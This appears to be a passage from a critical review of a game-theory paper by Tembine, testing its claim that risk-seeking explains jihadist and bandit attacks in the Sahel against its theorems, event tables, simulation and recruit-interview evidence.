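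Baier and Rittmannsberger (2025), in *Peace in an unequal world*, have registered a follow-up in which some richer players can give away part of their resources before the conflict game. Comparing those players' pairs with pairs who can't make transfers would test whether gifts prevent conflict, as Garfinkel and Syropoulos predict.

### Armed groups in the Sahel

Tembine claims that extreme risk-seeking can explain why jihadists and bandits in the Sahel attack much richer opponents. Theorem 18 states that disadvantaged sides are more likely to start conflicts, and Tembine's comment on it presents this as an empirical fact about the region and attributes it to scarcity and a taste for risk. The proof doesn't contain α, because it uses the condition for a surprise attack on an unarmed rival. It also gives only a condition under which peace fails, not a probability of attack.

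The paper's tables list 39 events in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger between 2006 and 2023 that Tembine regards as "last straws," small or local triggers with large consequences. They include jihadist assaults, but also coups, protests and a 2022 operation at Moura in which Mali's army reportedly killed hundreds of civilians. Because the tables include only events that had serious consequences, they can't show whether poor groups attack more often than rich ones. They also have no column for the attackers' resources, odds or attitude to risk.

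Timadie, the organization where Tembine has a laboratory, provides more useful evidence. It counted more than 300 attacks linked to market days over five years. Attackers arrive on motorcycles, in dozens or even hundreds, to loot, kidnap or spread terror. They used to ride in convoys, which villagers could sometimes spot in time. Now they travel separately among the traders and strike several places at once.

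These attackers may be far poorer than the Malian state, but they are much stronger than the people in a village market. Mali covers 1.24 million square kilometers, and Tembine notes that in many rural areas the state consists of one school or administrative post. The government's resources hardly matter in a raid that will be over before any soldiers arrive. Such a raid corresponds to the surprise attack on an unarmed rival in the grain example, which benefits a risk-averse group too.

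The simulation adds little to the case for risk-seeking. It has 50 types of actor, a synthetic population of 80 million and 155 rounds. Tembine models the intensity of conflict as a sine wave plus random noise, and derives deaths, damage and weapons sales from it. The violence pauses and then returns because the sine wave falls and rises, whatever the actors want, though Tembine considers the pattern consistent with the profits that some actors make from war. Tembine also doesn't compare runs in which armed groups like risk with runs in which they don't. A simulation would need at least that comparison to test the claim.

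Tembine's own account of Mali includes other explanations. "War entrepreneurs" sell weapons, sometimes on credit, and earn money as long as the fighting continues, whoever wins. Raiders sell stolen livestock in other markets. Children who saw their parents killed grow up wanting revenge.

Theorem 6 of the paper models revenge without attitudes to risk. People fight once their trauma passes a threshold, and each act of violence adds to everyone's trauma. Suppose 100 people have a trauma level of 0.96, the threshold is 1, and one outsider's attack counts as much as the acts of five people. The attack adds 5/105, or about 0.05, which takes all 100 past the threshold, so they start fighting. An analyst who saw only a poor community attacking a stronger one might call the attack a gamble, even though people in the model don't weigh the odds.

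Interviews with recruits also point to income and grievance. For *Journey to Extremism in Africa* (2023), the United Nations Development Programme interviewed about 2,200 people in eight countries, including Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. A quarter of those who had joined armed groups voluntarily gave work as their main reason. Nearly half described a specific event that had pushed them to join, and most of those people mentioned abuses, often by state forces. Recruits don't usually choose the targets, so their commanders might still be risk-seeking, but the recruits' reasons for joining are not evidence of that.

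The best cases for Tembine's claim are assaults on the army, because soldiers can shoot back. The tables include several, such as the 2019 attack on a camp at Inates in Niger that killed more than 70 people. Those attackers won, but the tables leave out assaults that soldiers beat off. A full count of successful and failed assaults would give a rough estimate of the odds these groups face. Risk-seeking becomes a serious explanation if they lose nine times in ten and could have lived tolerably without attacking, but if they win half the time, a risk-neutral commander might well have given the same orders.
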